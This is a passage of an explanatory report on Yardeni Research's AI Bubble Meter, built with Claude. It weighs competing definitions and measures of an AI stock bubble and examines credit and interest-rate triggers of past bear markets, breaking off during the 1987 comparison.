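# The Yardeni Research AI Bubble Meter and How to Judge Its Reading

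## What Yardeni Research released in October 2026

The AI Bubble Meter is a stock market indicator that Yardeni Research, an American investment research firm, released in October 2026. The firm built it with Claude, an AI model from Anthropic. The meter addresses the worry that investors were paying too much for companies tied to artificial intelligence and that a crash would follow, a worry that had grown along with share prices for several years.

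The meter's reading has three parts. The first is that AI shares are in a bubble, meaning their prices are far above what later earnings are likely to justify. The second is that the triggers of past bear markets, changes in credit or interest rates that precede and help start a deep fall in shares, have not fully emerged. The third is that only 9% of similar historical cases were followed by a bear market within two years. If all three are right, AI shares are overpriced but a crash is unlikely soon.

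A crash would affect many people besides technology investors. Fortune (2026) reported in January that the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies, had risen 79% since the end of 2022. Its ten biggest stocks made up roughly 40% of its value, a concentration last seen in the 1960s. If those ten lost half their value and the other stocks didn't move, the index would fall by about 20%, the usual threshold for a bear market.

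How the meter works is mostly unknown. The firm publishes its daily commentary through Yardeni QuickTakes, which has more than 26,000 subscribers and keeps much of its output behind a paywall. There appears to be no free account of the meter's exact release date, inputs, scale or current score. Claude's role is not public either, and could have been writing code, choosing measures or picking out the similar cases. Without the scale, a score is hard to interpret. A score of 60 would be alarming if the technology bubble of 1999 scored 65, but much less so if it scored 100.

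### The market terms

Seven terms come up constantly in arguments about the meter. The figures in the examples are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | A fall in a share index of at least 10%, but less than 20%, from its last peak | An index peaks at 8,000 and drops to 7,000 |
| Bear market | A fall of at least 20% from the last peak | The same index drops to 6,400 |
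| Forward P/E | Share price divided by the earnings analysts expect over the next twelve months | A $100 share with $5 of expected earnings has a forward P/E of 20 |
| Treasury yield | The yearly return on US government debt for a buyer who holds it until repayment | A $1,000 bond, bought at face value, pays $50 a year: a yield of 5% |
| Basis point | One hundredth of a percentage point | A yield that goes from 5.00% to 5.09% has risen 9 basis points |
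| Credit spread | The extra yield a borrower pays over a Treasury bond of the same maturity | A company pays 7% when the Treasury pays 5%: a spread of 200 basis points |
| Credit default swap | A contract in which one side pays a regular fee and the other covers the loss if a borrower defaults | At 200 basis points a year, cover on $10 million of debt costs $200,000 a year |

A company's borrowing rate is the Treasury yield plus the company's credit spread, so it can rise because Treasury yields have risen or because lenders trust the company less. Yardeni reported in *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields* (2026) that the 10-year Treasury yield fell 9 basis points to 5.10% on 15 October 2026. A company with a spread of 200 basis points would have paid about 7.1% to borrow for ten years that day. The price of a credit default swap also reflects lenders' trust, since it rises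 when investors think a default is more likely.

The firm's own forecasts depend on the forward P/E, since an index level equals expected earnings multiplied by that ratio. In September 2026 the firm expected the companies in the S&P 500 to earn $425 per index share in 2027. At a forward P/E of 19.8, that put the index at about 8,400 by the end of 2026. The firm then cut the P/E to 18.6 without changing its earnings forecast, which lowered the target to 7,900. Yardeni (2026) wrote in *Continue To Proceed With Caution* that the concern "isn't earnings; it's stock valuations."

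By the same arithmetic, a bear market can occur without a recession. If the index peaks at 8,000 and expected earnings stay at $425, a drop in the forward P/E from 18.8 to 15.1 would bring the index down to 6,400. Investors would only have to pay less for each dollar of expected earnings. The firm's forecast of no recession through 2029 therefore offers less assurance against a bear market than it may seem to.

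### Ed Yardeni's record and outlook

Ed Yardeni, the firm's president, has followed markets for more than four decades. In July 1983 he coined the term "bond vigilantes" for investors who push up yields by selling government bonds when they distrust a government's borrowing or its handling of inflation. The federal deficit was about $250 billion a year then and is now $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. With that history, he would naturally look for the start of a bear market in credit and interest rates.

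His other well-known phrase is the "Roaring 2020s", his August 2020 forecast of a decade of strong growth. Technology is central to the forecast. Yardeni Research's *Still Roaring* (2025) cited strong productivity and the firm's long-standing confidence in technology's effect on the economy. By late August 2026, Yardeni put the odds of the Roaring 2020s at 80%, according to 许's *大多头”Ed Yardeni：现在别追AI股，有AI疲劳了*, a Chinese-language report on Yardeni's interview with the financial news site MarketWatch. In the interview, he conceded that a bear market can happen without a recession, citing 2022 as the precedent.

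Yardeni began 2026 expecting the S&P 500 to end the year at 7,700. He raised that target to 8,250 in May and later to 8,400, each time after a strong earnings season. In August, he and his colleague Elias Griepentrog answered the four questions in the title of the post *Peak Fear? Peak Yields? Peak Earnings? Peak AI?* (2026) with "Yes, Maybe, No, and No." *Keeping on bullish*, an outside commentary on that post, called him the market's "most irrepressible bull".

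He then became more cautious. On 15 September he moved the 8,400 target back to mid-2027 and set 7,900 for the end of 2026, citing geopolitical conflict, rising bond yields, political uncertainty at home and doubts about AI shares. The index closed at 7,718.94 on 14 October, so even the lower target implied a rise of about 2% by the end of the year. On 24 October, with AI shares falling sharply, Yardeni (2026), in *US MARKETS CALL*, already saw some buying opportunities, though he expected better ones after the November elections. On 8 November, Yardeni (2026), in *GLOBAL MARKETS CALL*, described the backlash against AI as "a speed bump, not a roadblock". Three days later, eight weeks after the first warning, he asked in a headline whether it was *Time To Sound The All Clear Signal?* (2026).

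Yardeni has been wary of AI companies themselves for longer. In December 2025, Fortune noted, he said it no longer made sense to recommend overweighting technology stocks, which means holding a larger share of them than the index does. In the August 2026 interview, he advised against buying individual AI stocks. He said investors had "AI fatigue" and that it was hard to tell who would win, who would lose and who might blow up. He said anyone who wanted exposure should hold QQQ, a fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 index, because it probably contains both winners and losers, and the winners' gains should cover the losers' losses. He preferred financial and healthcare companies, which stand to gain by using AI, to the companies that sell it.

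So Yardeni is optimistic about the economy and the overall market, and cautiously optimistic about AI shares. The meter shows a bubble but little sign of a bear market, which is consistent with both views.

### Reading an optimist's indicator

That fit is a reason for caution. An indicator is useful to the extent that its reading would change if the facts were different, and a designer's expectations can weaken that link without any dishonesty. The designer has to choose the measures, the levels that count as dangerous, the past episodes that count as similar and the number of years to look ahead. A designer who expects no crash is more likely to question a first version that predicts one than a version that doesn't.

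Readers should give less weight to a reassuring reading from an optimist than to one from a neutral analyst, and more weight to an alarming one. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a bear market within two years is 25%. The neutral analyst's indicator gives a reassuring reading 80% of the time when no bear market is coming and 40% of the time when one is. The optimist's indicator does so 95% and 75% of the time, respectively. A reassuring reading then lowers the chance of a bear market to about 14% if it comes from the neutral analyst, but only to about 21% if it comes from the optimist. An alarming reading raises the chance to 50% if it comes from the neutral analyst and to about 63% if it comes from the optimist.

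By that rule, the finding of a bubble would deserve extra weight, and the findings about triggers and the 9% would deserve less. But the case for giving the bubble finding extra weight is weaker than it seems, because the firm does not treat "bubble" as especially bad news and could use the word while remaining bullish. *Still Roaring* agreed with Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, that bubbles speed up funding and bring forward AI's benefits. A post on Yardeni QuickTakes from the same month, October 2025, already described a bubble in technology shares, with "less air" than the one in 1999. The technology and communication sectors then made up 44.9% of the S&P 500's value and 37.4% of its expected earnings. At their peaks in the bubble of 1999–2000, the figures were 40.7% and 23.8%, a far wider gap.

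It is also unclear what "bubble" means in the meter. In the August interview, Yardeni denied there was a valuation bubble. The S&P 500 had a forward P/E of about 20, against 25 at the height of the dot-com boom, and semiconductor shares stood at about 17. He acknowledged irrational exuberance in analysts' earnings forecasts, though he thought strong results supported them. That concession may reconcile the interview with the October meter, since a forward P/E is only as reliable as the earnings forecast it uses. At an index level of 7,900, forecast earnings of $425 give a multiple of 18.6, but if earnings came in a fifth lower, at $340, buyers would have paid 23.2 times earnings. The firm may equally have changed its mind since August or built the meter around a different definition.

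The finding about triggers raises a different difficulty because one fact can support opposite readings. In mid-October lenders were demanding higher spreads from weaker AI borrowers such as CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, and Oracle, a software and cloud company. A pessimist might see this as a trigger. Yardeni (2026), in *US MARKET CALL*, offered what he called a "happier spin", in which the bond vigilantes were rationing money to the AI industry and higher borrowing costs should deflate the bubble "without bursting it". He doubted that this would lead to a recession or an economy-wide credit crunch. He may well be right, but whether a trigger has "fully emerged" depends on where Yardeni, as the meter's maker, draws the line, and he was arguing in public that the early signs were healthy.

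Yardeni's optimism does not make the meter's reading wrong. It served investors well during a long rise in share prices, although anyone who kept predicting a rise would have looked right in that period. He also turned cautious a month before the October sell-off. Because his optimism is well known, readers can allow for it. But they cannot treat the meter as independent of the firm's commentary until they know how much the outlook in that commentary shaped the meter's design.

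Judging the meter involves four questions. The first is whether there is a bubble, and by what definition, given that the firm's own president denied one kind of bubble two months earlier. The second is whether the triggers are present, and how far credit and interest rates must move before they count. The third is what the 9% measures: how many past cases it is based on, how those cases resemble the present, and how it compares with the base rate, the share of all two-year periods in which a bear market occurred. The fourth is how the firm made the tool, including what Claude did and whether the firm tested the tool on data Claude had not already seen.

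## Deciding whether AI stocks are in a bubble

Whether AI shares are in a bubble depends partly on what "bubble" means. At the start of 2026, two experienced investors disagreed about the same prices, largely because they defined the word differently. Jeremy Grantham, co-founder of the investment firm GMO, wrote that American shares had been in a bubble for a long time. Owen Lamont, a portfolio manager at Acadian Asset Management and a former finance professor, wrote that they were not in one yet.

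### Three definitions

GMO's definition uses prices alone. According to Grantham's *Valuing AI* (2026), the firm calls an asset a bubble when its inflation-adjusted price is two standard deviations above its long-term trend. A standard deviation measures how far prices usually are from the trend. If the trend puts an index at 4,000 and the standard deviation is 1,000 points, the index is in a bubble above 6,000. If the gaps between price and trend followed a bell curve, prices would be that high about 2% of the time.

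GMO found more than 300 such episodes across many kinds of assets. Grantham wrote that prices in large developed stock markets had always fallen back to their old trend, as American shares did after their peaks in 1929, 1972 and 2000. Oil after 1970 and developing markets such as India instead moved to a new trend because the underlying economics had changed.

The rule fits one recent episode badly. American shares peaked in December 2021 and fell 25% the next year, but never returned to trend. Grantham says the arrival of ChatGPT cut the decline short, and he still expects prices to return to trend "sooner or later". Because he gives no deadline, it is hard to say what would prove him wrong. The rule also leaves out earnings, so it can't distinguish a mania from a price increase backed by a lasting rise in profits.

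Another definition compares prices with the earnings companies could plausibly produce. This is closest to the everyday meaning of "overpriced", but it requires a long-range forecast. The simplest model assumes that a share's yearly payout grows at a steady rate forever. The share is then worth next year's payout divided by the difference between the return investors require and the growth rate. With a $4 payout next year, an 8% required return and 4% growth, the share is worth $100. At 5% growth it is worth $133, and at 3% it is worth $80. Two reasonable people whose long-run growth forecasts differ by one percentage point can therefore disagree about whether the share is a bargain at $120.

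Lamont's definition includes the behaviour of investors. Lamont, in *We are Not in an AI Bubble*, defined a bubble as a rise in prices that sustains itself and leads to speculative trading in something obviously overvalued. He looks for four signs, which he calls the Four Horsemen of the Bubble Apocalypse:

- **Overvaluation:** prices are unreasonably high by historical norms and in the opinion of experts.
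- **Bubble beliefs:** unusually many investors think prices are too high but will rise further.
- **Issuance:** companies sell unusually large amounts of new stock and buy back unusually little.
- **Inflows:** unusually many newcomers are buying.

Lamont applies the test to the whole US stock market, weighted by company size, so a frenzy in a few small stocks would not count. Wasteful spending on data centres would not count either, unless share prices were also clearly too high. His verdict is therefore not directly about AI shares, which are the meter's subject.

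It is unclear what Yardeni means by "bubble". In *US SECTORS CALL* on 25 October, Yardeni (2026) wrote that "bubbles inflate valuation multiples" and pointed out that multiples had shrunk in 2026. Yet eight days earlier he had written about an AI bubble that needed deflating, and on 8 November he headlined a post "Air Coming Out Of AI Bubble". The statements are compatible if he thinks the bubble formed before 2026 and has been shrinking since. A meter built on that view could show a bubble while the firm's favourite valuation measure was falling.

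### Forward P/E and CAPE

Four measures dominate the argument. Figures marked "est." are rough calculations, explained in the text.

| Measure | Formula | Peak around 2000 | Latest in 2026 | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward P/E | Price ÷ earnings expected over the next twelve months | S&P 500: about 25; technology: 58 | S&P 500: 18.6 in late October, about 17 on 20 November (est.); technology: 19.0 in late October | Forecasts may be too high |
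| CAPE | Price ÷ average inflation-adjusted earnings of the past ten years | 43.5 | 40 in January, 35–39 in late November (est.) | Profits may have risen for good |
| Relative share | Technology's share of market value ÷ its share of expected earnings | 1.71, including communications | 1.02 in late October, below 1 on 5 November, technology alone | The whole market may be overpriced |
| Net issuance | (Stock issued − stock bought back, over twelve months) ÷ total market value | More than 5% | 3.1% on 12 November | One huge listing can dominate |

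The market of 2026 looks little like that of 2000 by forward P/E. Yardeni reported that the S&P 500's ratio fell from 22.2 at the end of 2025 to 18.6 in late October, and the technology sector's fell from 26.5 to 19.0. *AI is eating the market and Wall Street strategists have bubble brain* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites Jeff Buchbinder of the brokerage LPL Financial, who put the technology sector's ratio at 58 at the 2000 peak. By 20 November the S&P 500 had lost most of its gain for the year and was up 1.0%. *US SECTORS CALL* (Yardeni, 2026) attributes the sell-off more to lower multiples than to lower earnings forecasts. If forecasts held at their October level, the index's forward P/E was about 17.

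CAPE, the cyclically adjusted price-to-earnings ratio, is much more worrying. It uses average earnings over ten years to smooth out booms and recessions. The financial historian Edward Chancellor, who wrote the second part of Grantham's article, put the average CAPE since 1880 at 17.6. CAPE peaked at 32.6 in 1929 and 43.5 in early 2000, and stood at 40 in January 2026.

The economist Menzie Chinn wrote in Econbrowser's *A Timely Note from Justin Fox* (2026) that in November forward P/Es were "way down" while CAPE was "still very high". The index was close to its level at the start of the year and the ten-year average of earnings was somewhat higher, so CAPE was probably between 35 and 39, at least twice its long-run average.

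CAPE and the forward P/E use the same price, so they differ only in their measure of earnings. Dividing CAPE by the forward P/E cancels the price and leaves expected earnings divided by the average earnings of the past decade. That figure was about 1.7 in early 2000 (43.5 ÷ 25), 1.8 at the start of 2026 and a little over 2 by late November, when analysts expected companies to earn more than twice their ten-year average. Some of the gap comes from accounting, since CAPE uses reported earnings while analysts usually leave out one-off costs. Most of the change during 2026 came from the forecasts, which rose by nearly a third in ten months. The ten-year average moves slowly and still includes the pandemic year of 2020.

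So which ratio is the better guide depends on future profits. CAPE overstates the danger if profits stay near the level analysts expect, while the forward P/E understates it if they fall back toward the average of the past decade. Neither ratio is much use for predicting when prices will fall. CAPE passed its 1929 peak in mid-1997, and shares kept rising for almost three years.

### Technology's share of value and of earnings

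Another approach is to divide the technology sector's share of market value by its share of expected earnings, which shows whether investors pay more for a dollar of technology earnings than for a dollar of other earnings. This ratio equals the sector's forward P/E divided by the forward P/E of the whole index.

Technology and communication companies together made up 44.9% of the index's market value and 37.4% of its expected earnings in October 2025, according to Yardeni QuickTakes. That is a ratio of 1.20, against 1.71 (40.7% ÷ 23.8%) at the peaks of 1999–2000. The index's forward P/E was 22.7 in October 2025, so investors were paying about 27 times expected earnings for the two sectors and about 20 times for everything else. The same calculation for 2000, with an index P/E of 25, gives about 43 and a little under 20. Relative to expected earnings, the rest of the market cost about the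 same in both periods, but the two sectors cost much more in 2000.

The comparison is rough because the sectors' share of value and their share of earnings may have peaked in different months of 1999 or 2000. If technology's share of earnings was still below its peak when prices peaked, the true ratio was higher than 1.71. The communication sector has also changed since 2000, when it consisted mainly of telephone companies. Alphabet and Meta now make up 81.8% of its value.

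Since October 2025 the premium has disappeared, at least for the technology sector alone. The ratio fell from 1.19 at the end of 2025 to 1.02 in late October 2026, according to Yardeni's figures. On 5 November the sector's forward P/E fell slightly below that of the index, the first time it had been lower since 2017, according to Reuters figures cited in EconoTimes' *S&P 500 Information Technology Sector Trades at Valuation Discount* (2026).

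This is good evidence against a repeat of 2000, but a relative measure can't detect a market in which everything is too expensive. It also doesn't account for differences in how believable the forecasts are. If investors doubt the technology forecasts more than the others, they will pay less for each forecast dollar, so the sector will look cheap. The technology sector also leaves out Amazon and Tesla, which are classified elsewhere. Ranking companies by size avoids this problem. Lichtenberg reported that the ten largest companies had 41% of the index's value and 34% of its profits in May, a ratio of 1.21.

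### Share issuance

Lamont gives particular weight to whether companies are selling their own stock. He reasons that executives know their businesses better than outsiders do, so companies tend to sell shares when the price is too high and buy them back when it is too low. Net issuance is the stock that companies issue over twelve months, including initial public offerings (IPOs, in which a company first sells shares to the public), minus buybacks.

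Lamont wrote in Acadian Asset Management's *The smart money is selling equity* that companies had issued a net $2.4 trillion of stock in the twelve months to 12 November 2026, or 3.1% of the market's value. A year earlier, they had been net buyers of stock. The November figure was still below the peaks of 1999–2000 and 2021.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘70% chance’ we’re already in an AI bubble*, reported that SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which went public in June, accounted for $2.2 trillion of the $2.4 trillion. Lamont's method counts a newly listed company at its full market value, even though such companies usually sell only a small part of their stock. Without SpaceX, net issuance was $192 billion, about 0.25% of the market.

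That remainder is also concentrated in a few companies. The "Magnificent Seven" (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla) issued a net $276 billion of stock, whereas in the year to November 2024 they bought back a net $144 billion. Excluding them and SpaceX, companies still bought back about $84 billion more stock than they issued.

Lamont's two posts don't seem to use the same scale, which makes it hard to compare the 3.1% with earlier peaks. The older post puts the 2021 issuance peak at just over 2% and net buybacks at around $500 billion a year in late 2025. In the newer post, the 2021 peak is above 3.1%, and net buybacks were only $69 billion in the year to November 2025. The 2000 peak of "more than 5%" comes from the older post, so the 3.1% may be further below it than it looks.

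It is also hard to tell why companies issue stock. Lamont acknowledged in *Bubble Watch, Part 1* that many things besides price affect the decision. Meta, for example, plans to raise nearly $98 billion for AI spending, and it might need that money at any share price. When asked whether companies were selling stock because the market was too expensive or because they had data centres to build, Lamont told Lichtenberg, "I'm not sure. Could be both." The measure also missed the private money that went into AI earlier. AI start-ups raised more than $200 billion in 2025, according to Chancellor.

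New shares can also push prices down, because investors have to find the money to buy them. In *A Catalyst for the AI Bubble Break*, Inker and Pease (2026) ask whether a growing supply of shares could end the bubble even if demand for AI holds up.

### Are the earnings themselves inflated?

Yardeni's main argument against a 1999-style bubble is that profits have driven the market in 2026. *Irrational Exuberance In S&P 500 FEMO?* (Yardeni, 2026) reported on 21 October that the S&P 500 was up 13.3% for the year while its forward P/E was down 13.5%. (FEMO is his abbreviation for "fabulous earnings momentum".) Expected earnings had risen 31.0%, which accounts for the whole gain (1.31 × 0.865 = 1.133). Investors were paying less for each dollar of expected profit, whereas in a speculative frenzy they pay more.

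Yardeni has reason to take analysts' forecasts seriously, and some have turned out too low. *US SECTORS CALL* (Yardeni, 2026) reports that in August Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, forecast 70% revenue growth for its next financial year, when analysts had been expecting 45%. In December, *Are Analysts Irrationally Exuberant About Both Tech and Non-Tech Earnings?* (Yardeni, 2026) argued that forecasts for the coming 52 weeks tend to be fairly accurate, with an important exception: analysts don't foresee recessions and cut their forecasts only once one has arrived.

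Lamont's reply concerns a longer period. He calculated that analysts since 1985 have predicted earnings growth of about 13% a year on average, while companies delivered about 7%, as reported in *"Yet another way in which 2026 is looking like 1999"* (Lichtenberg, 2026). After five years, that difference leaves earnings 24% below the forecast. Lamont also drew on research by Pedro Bordalo and colleagues, who found that good earnings today make investors too optimistic about future earnings. By June 2026 the expected long-term growth rate had reached 20.2%, above an earlier high of 18.6%, according to PureSource News's summary of Lamont's post. After five years, earnings would be 27% below the level implied by that rate if they grew 13% a year, and 44% below it if they grew 7%.

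Yardeni and Lamont can both be right, because analysts may predict next year's earnings well and still misjudge earnings over the following four years. A forward P/E uses only next year's earnings, so it is misleadingly low when those earnings are near a peak. Grantham's example is October 1929, when investors paid a then-record 21 times earnings that were unusually high.

The most important reason to suspect that AI profits are temporarily high is the accounting for equipment. A company that sells chips records its profit at once, while the buyer spreads the cost over the years it expects to use them. Suppose a cloud company buys $60 billion of chips that it expects to last six years, and the chipmaker earns $30 billion on the sale. In the first year the chipmaker's profit rises by $30 billion and the buyer's falls by only $10 billion. Together they report $20 billion of extra profit before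 customers have paid anything to use the chips. If the buyer orders nothing the next year, the chipmaker no longer has that $30 billion of profit, but the buyer still records a $10 billion cost.

If the assumed lifetime were three years instead of six, the buyer's yearly cost would be $20 billion and the first-year gain would be halved. Chancellor noted that Google and Microsoft lengthened their assumed lifetimes from three years in 2020 to six in 2025, and Meta went from three to five and a half. Cash figures show the spending when it happens. Meta's free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, turned negative in the third quarter of 2026 for the first time since the company's 2012 IPO.

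Some profits come from rising valuations. In July the blogger dshr (2026) quoted an estimate that Alphabet, Amazon and Nvidia had reported $69.2 billion of gains from outside their normal business in the first quarter, mostly increases in the value of investments that are hard to sell. By that estimate, the gains raised the S&P 500's earnings for the quarter by about 12%. When the investments are stakes in AI companies, higher AI valuations raise earnings, which then seem to justify higher valuations. The effect on the forward P/E is less clear, because analysts often exclude such gains from their forecasts.

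The growth in earnings forecasts was also concentrated in a few industries. In May, according to Lichtenberg's report on strategists' views, Goldman Sachs found that expected S&P 500 earnings for 2027 had risen 8% since January, but barely at all without AI infrastructure and energy companies. Yardeni wrote in October that much of the optimism was about semiconductors, and asked whether the boom in that industry could last.

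The economist David Levy tried to avoid the problem of unusually high profits by comparing share values with output. In August he wrote in Haver Analytics' *Never Have Investors Paid So Much for So Little Corporate Output* (2026) that American corporations were worth between 485% and 490% of their yearly value added, which is roughly their sales minus what they buy from other firms. The figure was 302% at the 2000 peak and averaged 115% from 1947 to 1995. Share value divided by value added equals the P/E multiplied by profits as a share of value added. Since P/Es were lower in 2026 than in 2000, a higher profit share must explain the increase since 2000. Levy admits that share prices reflect foreign profits while value added covers only domestic output, but he argues that this mismatch is far too small to account for the rise.

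So Yardeni is right that higher multiples did not drive the market up in 2026, but there could still be a bubble, because the profits themselves could be inflated. Strong sales don't rule one out either. The investment firm GQG, which moved out of AI shares in late 2024 and early 2025 and missed large gains, argued in Morningstar's *GQG* that strong chip orders may be the best sign of a bubble. A slowdown in AI companies' spending would provide better evidence. If chipmakers' profits held up during it because customers were paying for useful services, the forecasts would look sound. No such slowdown has happened so far, and in October Meta raised the minimum it expects to spend in 2026 to $135 billion.

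### Why Lamont moved to 70%

At the start of the year, Lamont saw three of his four signs of a bubble. He called overvaluation plausible, though not a "slam-dunk case". Investors also held bubble beliefs, with 67% of individual investors saying in an October 2025 survey that the market was overvalued. Money was flowing in from foreigners and from American amateurs. The fourth sign, issuance, was missing. Lamont gave issuance and overvaluation the most weight because they are easier to measure and compare across time. He told Fortune (2026) that perhaps he should say there was "not a bubble yet".

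His tone changed before the evidence on issuance was complete. Fortune (2026) reported that in June, just before the SpaceX IPO, he warned on his blog of a coming "season of chaos". By 18 November he had told Lichtenberg there was a 70% chance that the US market was already in an AI bubble. "I think we basically have all four horsemen now," he said. He also thought the case for overvaluation had strengthened because long-term interest rates after inflation had risen by about one percentage point, which makes bonds a better alternative to shares.

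The rise in interest rates strengthens the case for a bubble only for someone who already distrusts the earnings forecasts. Lamont compares the return on shares, estimated as earnings divided by price, with the inflation-adjusted yield on 10-year Treasury bonds. In late 2025 shares offered between 1.6 and 2.6 percentage points more than bonds, whereas in the bubble of 2000 the advantage was zero or negative. Using expected earnings, the advantage was probably still close to 3 points in November 2026, because the fall in the forward P/E offset the rise in rates. Using ten-year average earnings, it had probably shrunk to about 1 point or less.

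It is also uncertain whether all four signs were present. Lamont conceded that one company is not enough for a "wave of issuance", but said waves may be more concentrated in a market dominated by a few very large companies. Bank of America's November survey found that fund managers had cut their extra holdings of technology shares from a net 37% to 12%, the biggest one-month drop since 2006. This doesn't contradict Lamont's inflows sign, which concerns new investors, but professional investors don't behave this way at the height of a mania.

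Widespread talk of a bubble can also be read in two ways. Lamont considers it a warning sign if people expect prices to keep rising anyway. In October 2025, Yardeni QuickTakes described it as comforting because there had been less talk of a bubble in 1999. Chancellor disputes that account, writing that the mainstream press identified every past technology bubble while it was happening.

The 70% is Lamont's judgement, and he has not published a formula for it. It is also the chance that a bubble exists, not the chance of a crash. What makes it informative is that he had said in advance what would change his mind. His January post described what a full AI bubble might look like, and only part of that has happened:

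- SpaceX and Anthropic have gone public, as he suggested they might.
- The Magnificent Seven have issued $276 billion of stock, against the $1 trillion he imagined.
- CAPE is nowhere near 80, the level Japan reached in 1989.
- The Nasdaq-100 has not doubled in a year.

In November he said a successful Anthropic IPO and a wave of smaller ones, about five a week, would help make him certain. Anthropic went public the next day, and *Why Anthropic’s Public Debut Could Be a Reality Check* (Ansari, 2026) called it the biggest IPO in history. The Associated Press reported that the first day's close valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. Counting Anthropic at full value, as Lamont counts SpaceX, would raise net issuance to around 5% of the market and make the figure depend on two companies instead of one.

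### The case that there is no bubble

The best argument against a bubble starts with technology stock prices, which are lower relative to expected earnings than they were in 2000. In late October the sector cost 19 times expected earnings. If earnings turned out to be half what analysts forecast, buyers would have paid 38 times earnings, still well below the 58 times forecast earnings that investors paid in 2000. Stocks have also risen less than they did in the 1990s. Buchbinder calculated that by May 2026 the Nasdaq-100 had risen about 140% since the launch of ChatGPT. It rose 1,090% between the 1995 stock market debut of Netscape, an early web browser company, and the peak in March 2000.

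The alarming measures all assume that the past is a good guide to profits. GMO compares prices with an old trend, CAPE uses old earnings, and Levy's ratio looks high partly because margins used to be lower. A technology that permanently raised profits, as AI may, would push all three measures to alarming levels even without a mania. GMO's study includes cases in which prices never returned to the old trend, though none was in a large developed stock market. Economists at Goldman Sachs found that new technologies have tended to help the largest firms pull ahead. If AI does the same, today's leaders would be able to keep their high margins for a long time.

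Lamont's evidence is consistent with this view. He said in November that the market "might be overvalued, but it is not absurdly overvalued", and he defines a bubble as requiring an obviously overvalued asset. Companies other than SpaceX and the Magnificent Seven were still buying back stock, and those giants had an obvious use for the money they raised.

The case against a repeat of 2000, when investors paid extreme multiples for technology earnings, is strong. The case against a bubble in profits is weaker, because it relies on low multiples calculated from the disputed profit forecasts. Yardeni (2026) made the same qualification in September in *Tech Is Top Dog Again As Investors Conclude It Is Cheap*, writing that stocks had become cheaper, assuming that analysts' "exuberant" expectations were right.

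## Checking credit and interest rates for the triggers of past bear markets

Even an obvious bubble can last for years, so the meter's second finding, that the triggers of past bear markets have not fully emerged, matters more for timing than its first. In October 2026 that finding was true of the average large American company, which could still borrow at rates only slightly above the government's. It was harder to defend for long-term interest rates, which had risen about as much in a year as they did before the 2000 peak. It was wrong for the weakest AI borrowers, whose bonds investors were dumping. The finding is also less reassuring than it seems, because some past bear markets began without any trigger.

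### How dearer borrowing ends a boom

A company that builds with borrowed money has to refinance when its loans fall due, which means borrowing again to repay the first lenders. For example, a hypothetical data-centre company that owes $10 billion at 7% pays $700 million a year in interest, which it can cover if it earns $1 billion a year before interest. If it had to refinance at 11%, its interest would rise to $1.1 billion a year, more than it earns. Lenders may therefore refuse to lend at any interest rate, in which case the company defaults.

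Managers usually cut investment well before then. Suppose the company cancels a $3 billion chip order on which the chipmaker would have made $1.5 billion. If investors were paying 20 times earnings for the chipmaker and had expected such orders every year, the chipmaker loses $30 billion of market value, three times the borrower's entire debt. Even a chipmaker with no debt can therefore lose a large part of its share price because of a customer's credit problem.

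Higher interest rates also lower share prices directly, because investors discount future profits more heavily when bonds pay more. The earlier example of a $100 share, with a $4 payout growing 4% a year, assumed that investors require an 8% return. If they require 9% and nothing else changes, the share is worth $80, a large enough fall to count as a bear market. But rates often rise because the economy is growing faster, and if the growth rate of payouts also rises by one percentage point, the share is still worth $100.

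Distant profits lose the most value when interest rates rise. A profit of $100 due in two years is worth $85.70 today at a discount rate of 8% and $84.20 at 9%, a loss of 2%. The same profit due in twenty years drops from $21.50 to $17.80, a loss of 17%. Companies that expect to earn most of their AI profits in the 2030s and later are therefore more exposed to interest rates than a supermarket chain is.

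Falling share prices then make borrowing harder still. Shareholders lose their money before lenders do, so the value of a company above its debts protects its lenders. When the share price falls, that protection shrinks and lenders ask for a higher spread. A wider spread can therefore cause a fall in share prices or just result from one, which makes spreads tricky to use as a warning.

### The five bear markets since 1987

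The natural measure of credit stress is the spread on high-yield bonds, which rating agencies consider riskier than "investment grade" bonds. However, S&P Global (2021) noted that the main high-yield index has spreads adjusted for early repayment only from December 1996, too late to cover the 1987 bear market. Since April 2026, FRED, the public database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, has carried only three years of these spreads. A workable substitute is the yield on bonds that Moody's rates Baa, the lowest tier of investment grade. FRED's *Moody's Seasoned Baa Corporate Bond Yield* starts in 1919.

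Each cell below gives three monthly averages, calculated from Federal Reserve and Moody's data, for a year before the S&P 500 peaked, the month of the peak, and six months after it. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), America's central bank, steers the policy rate, which is the interest rate banks pay each other for overnight loans. The Baa spread is the Baa yield minus the 10-year Treasury yield. Rates are in percent and spreads in percentage points. The last row instead compares October 2026 with a year earlier, using the 10-year yield on 15 October.

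| Peak | Fall in the index | Policy rate | 10-year Treasury yield | Baa spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 1987 | 34% | 6.17 → 6.73 → 6.58 | 7.17 → 8.76 → 8.21 | 3.01 → 2.04 → 2.41 |
| March 2000 | 49% | 4.81 → 5.85 → 6.52 | 5.23 → 6.26 → 5.80 | 2.30 → 2.11 → 2.55 |
| October 2007 | 57% | 5.25 → 4.76 → 2.28 | 4.73 → 4.53 → 3.68 | 1.69 → 1.95 → 3.29 |
| February 2020 | 34% | 2.40 → 1.58 → 0.10 | 2.68 → 1.50 → 0.65 | 2.27 → 2.11 → 2.62 |
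| January 2022 | 25% | 0.09 → 0.08 → 1.68 | 1.08 → 1.76 → 2.90 | 2.16 → 1.82 → 2.31 |
| October 2026, for comparison | – | 4.09 → about 3.9 | 4.06 → 5.10 | about 1.5 in October |

Rising long-term interest rates were the trigger in 1987. In the year to August, bond investors pushed up the 10-year yield by 1.6 percentage points, while the Fed raised its policy rate by only 0.6. The gap between 10-year and three-month yields widened from 148 basis points in early January to 255 at the end of August, according to *10Y-3M Yield Spread in 1987*. The 10-year yield kept rising after the index peaked and averaged 9.5% in October, when the index fell by a fifth in a single day. Credit markets showed no sign of trouble, since the Baa spread had narrowed by a percentage point over the year.

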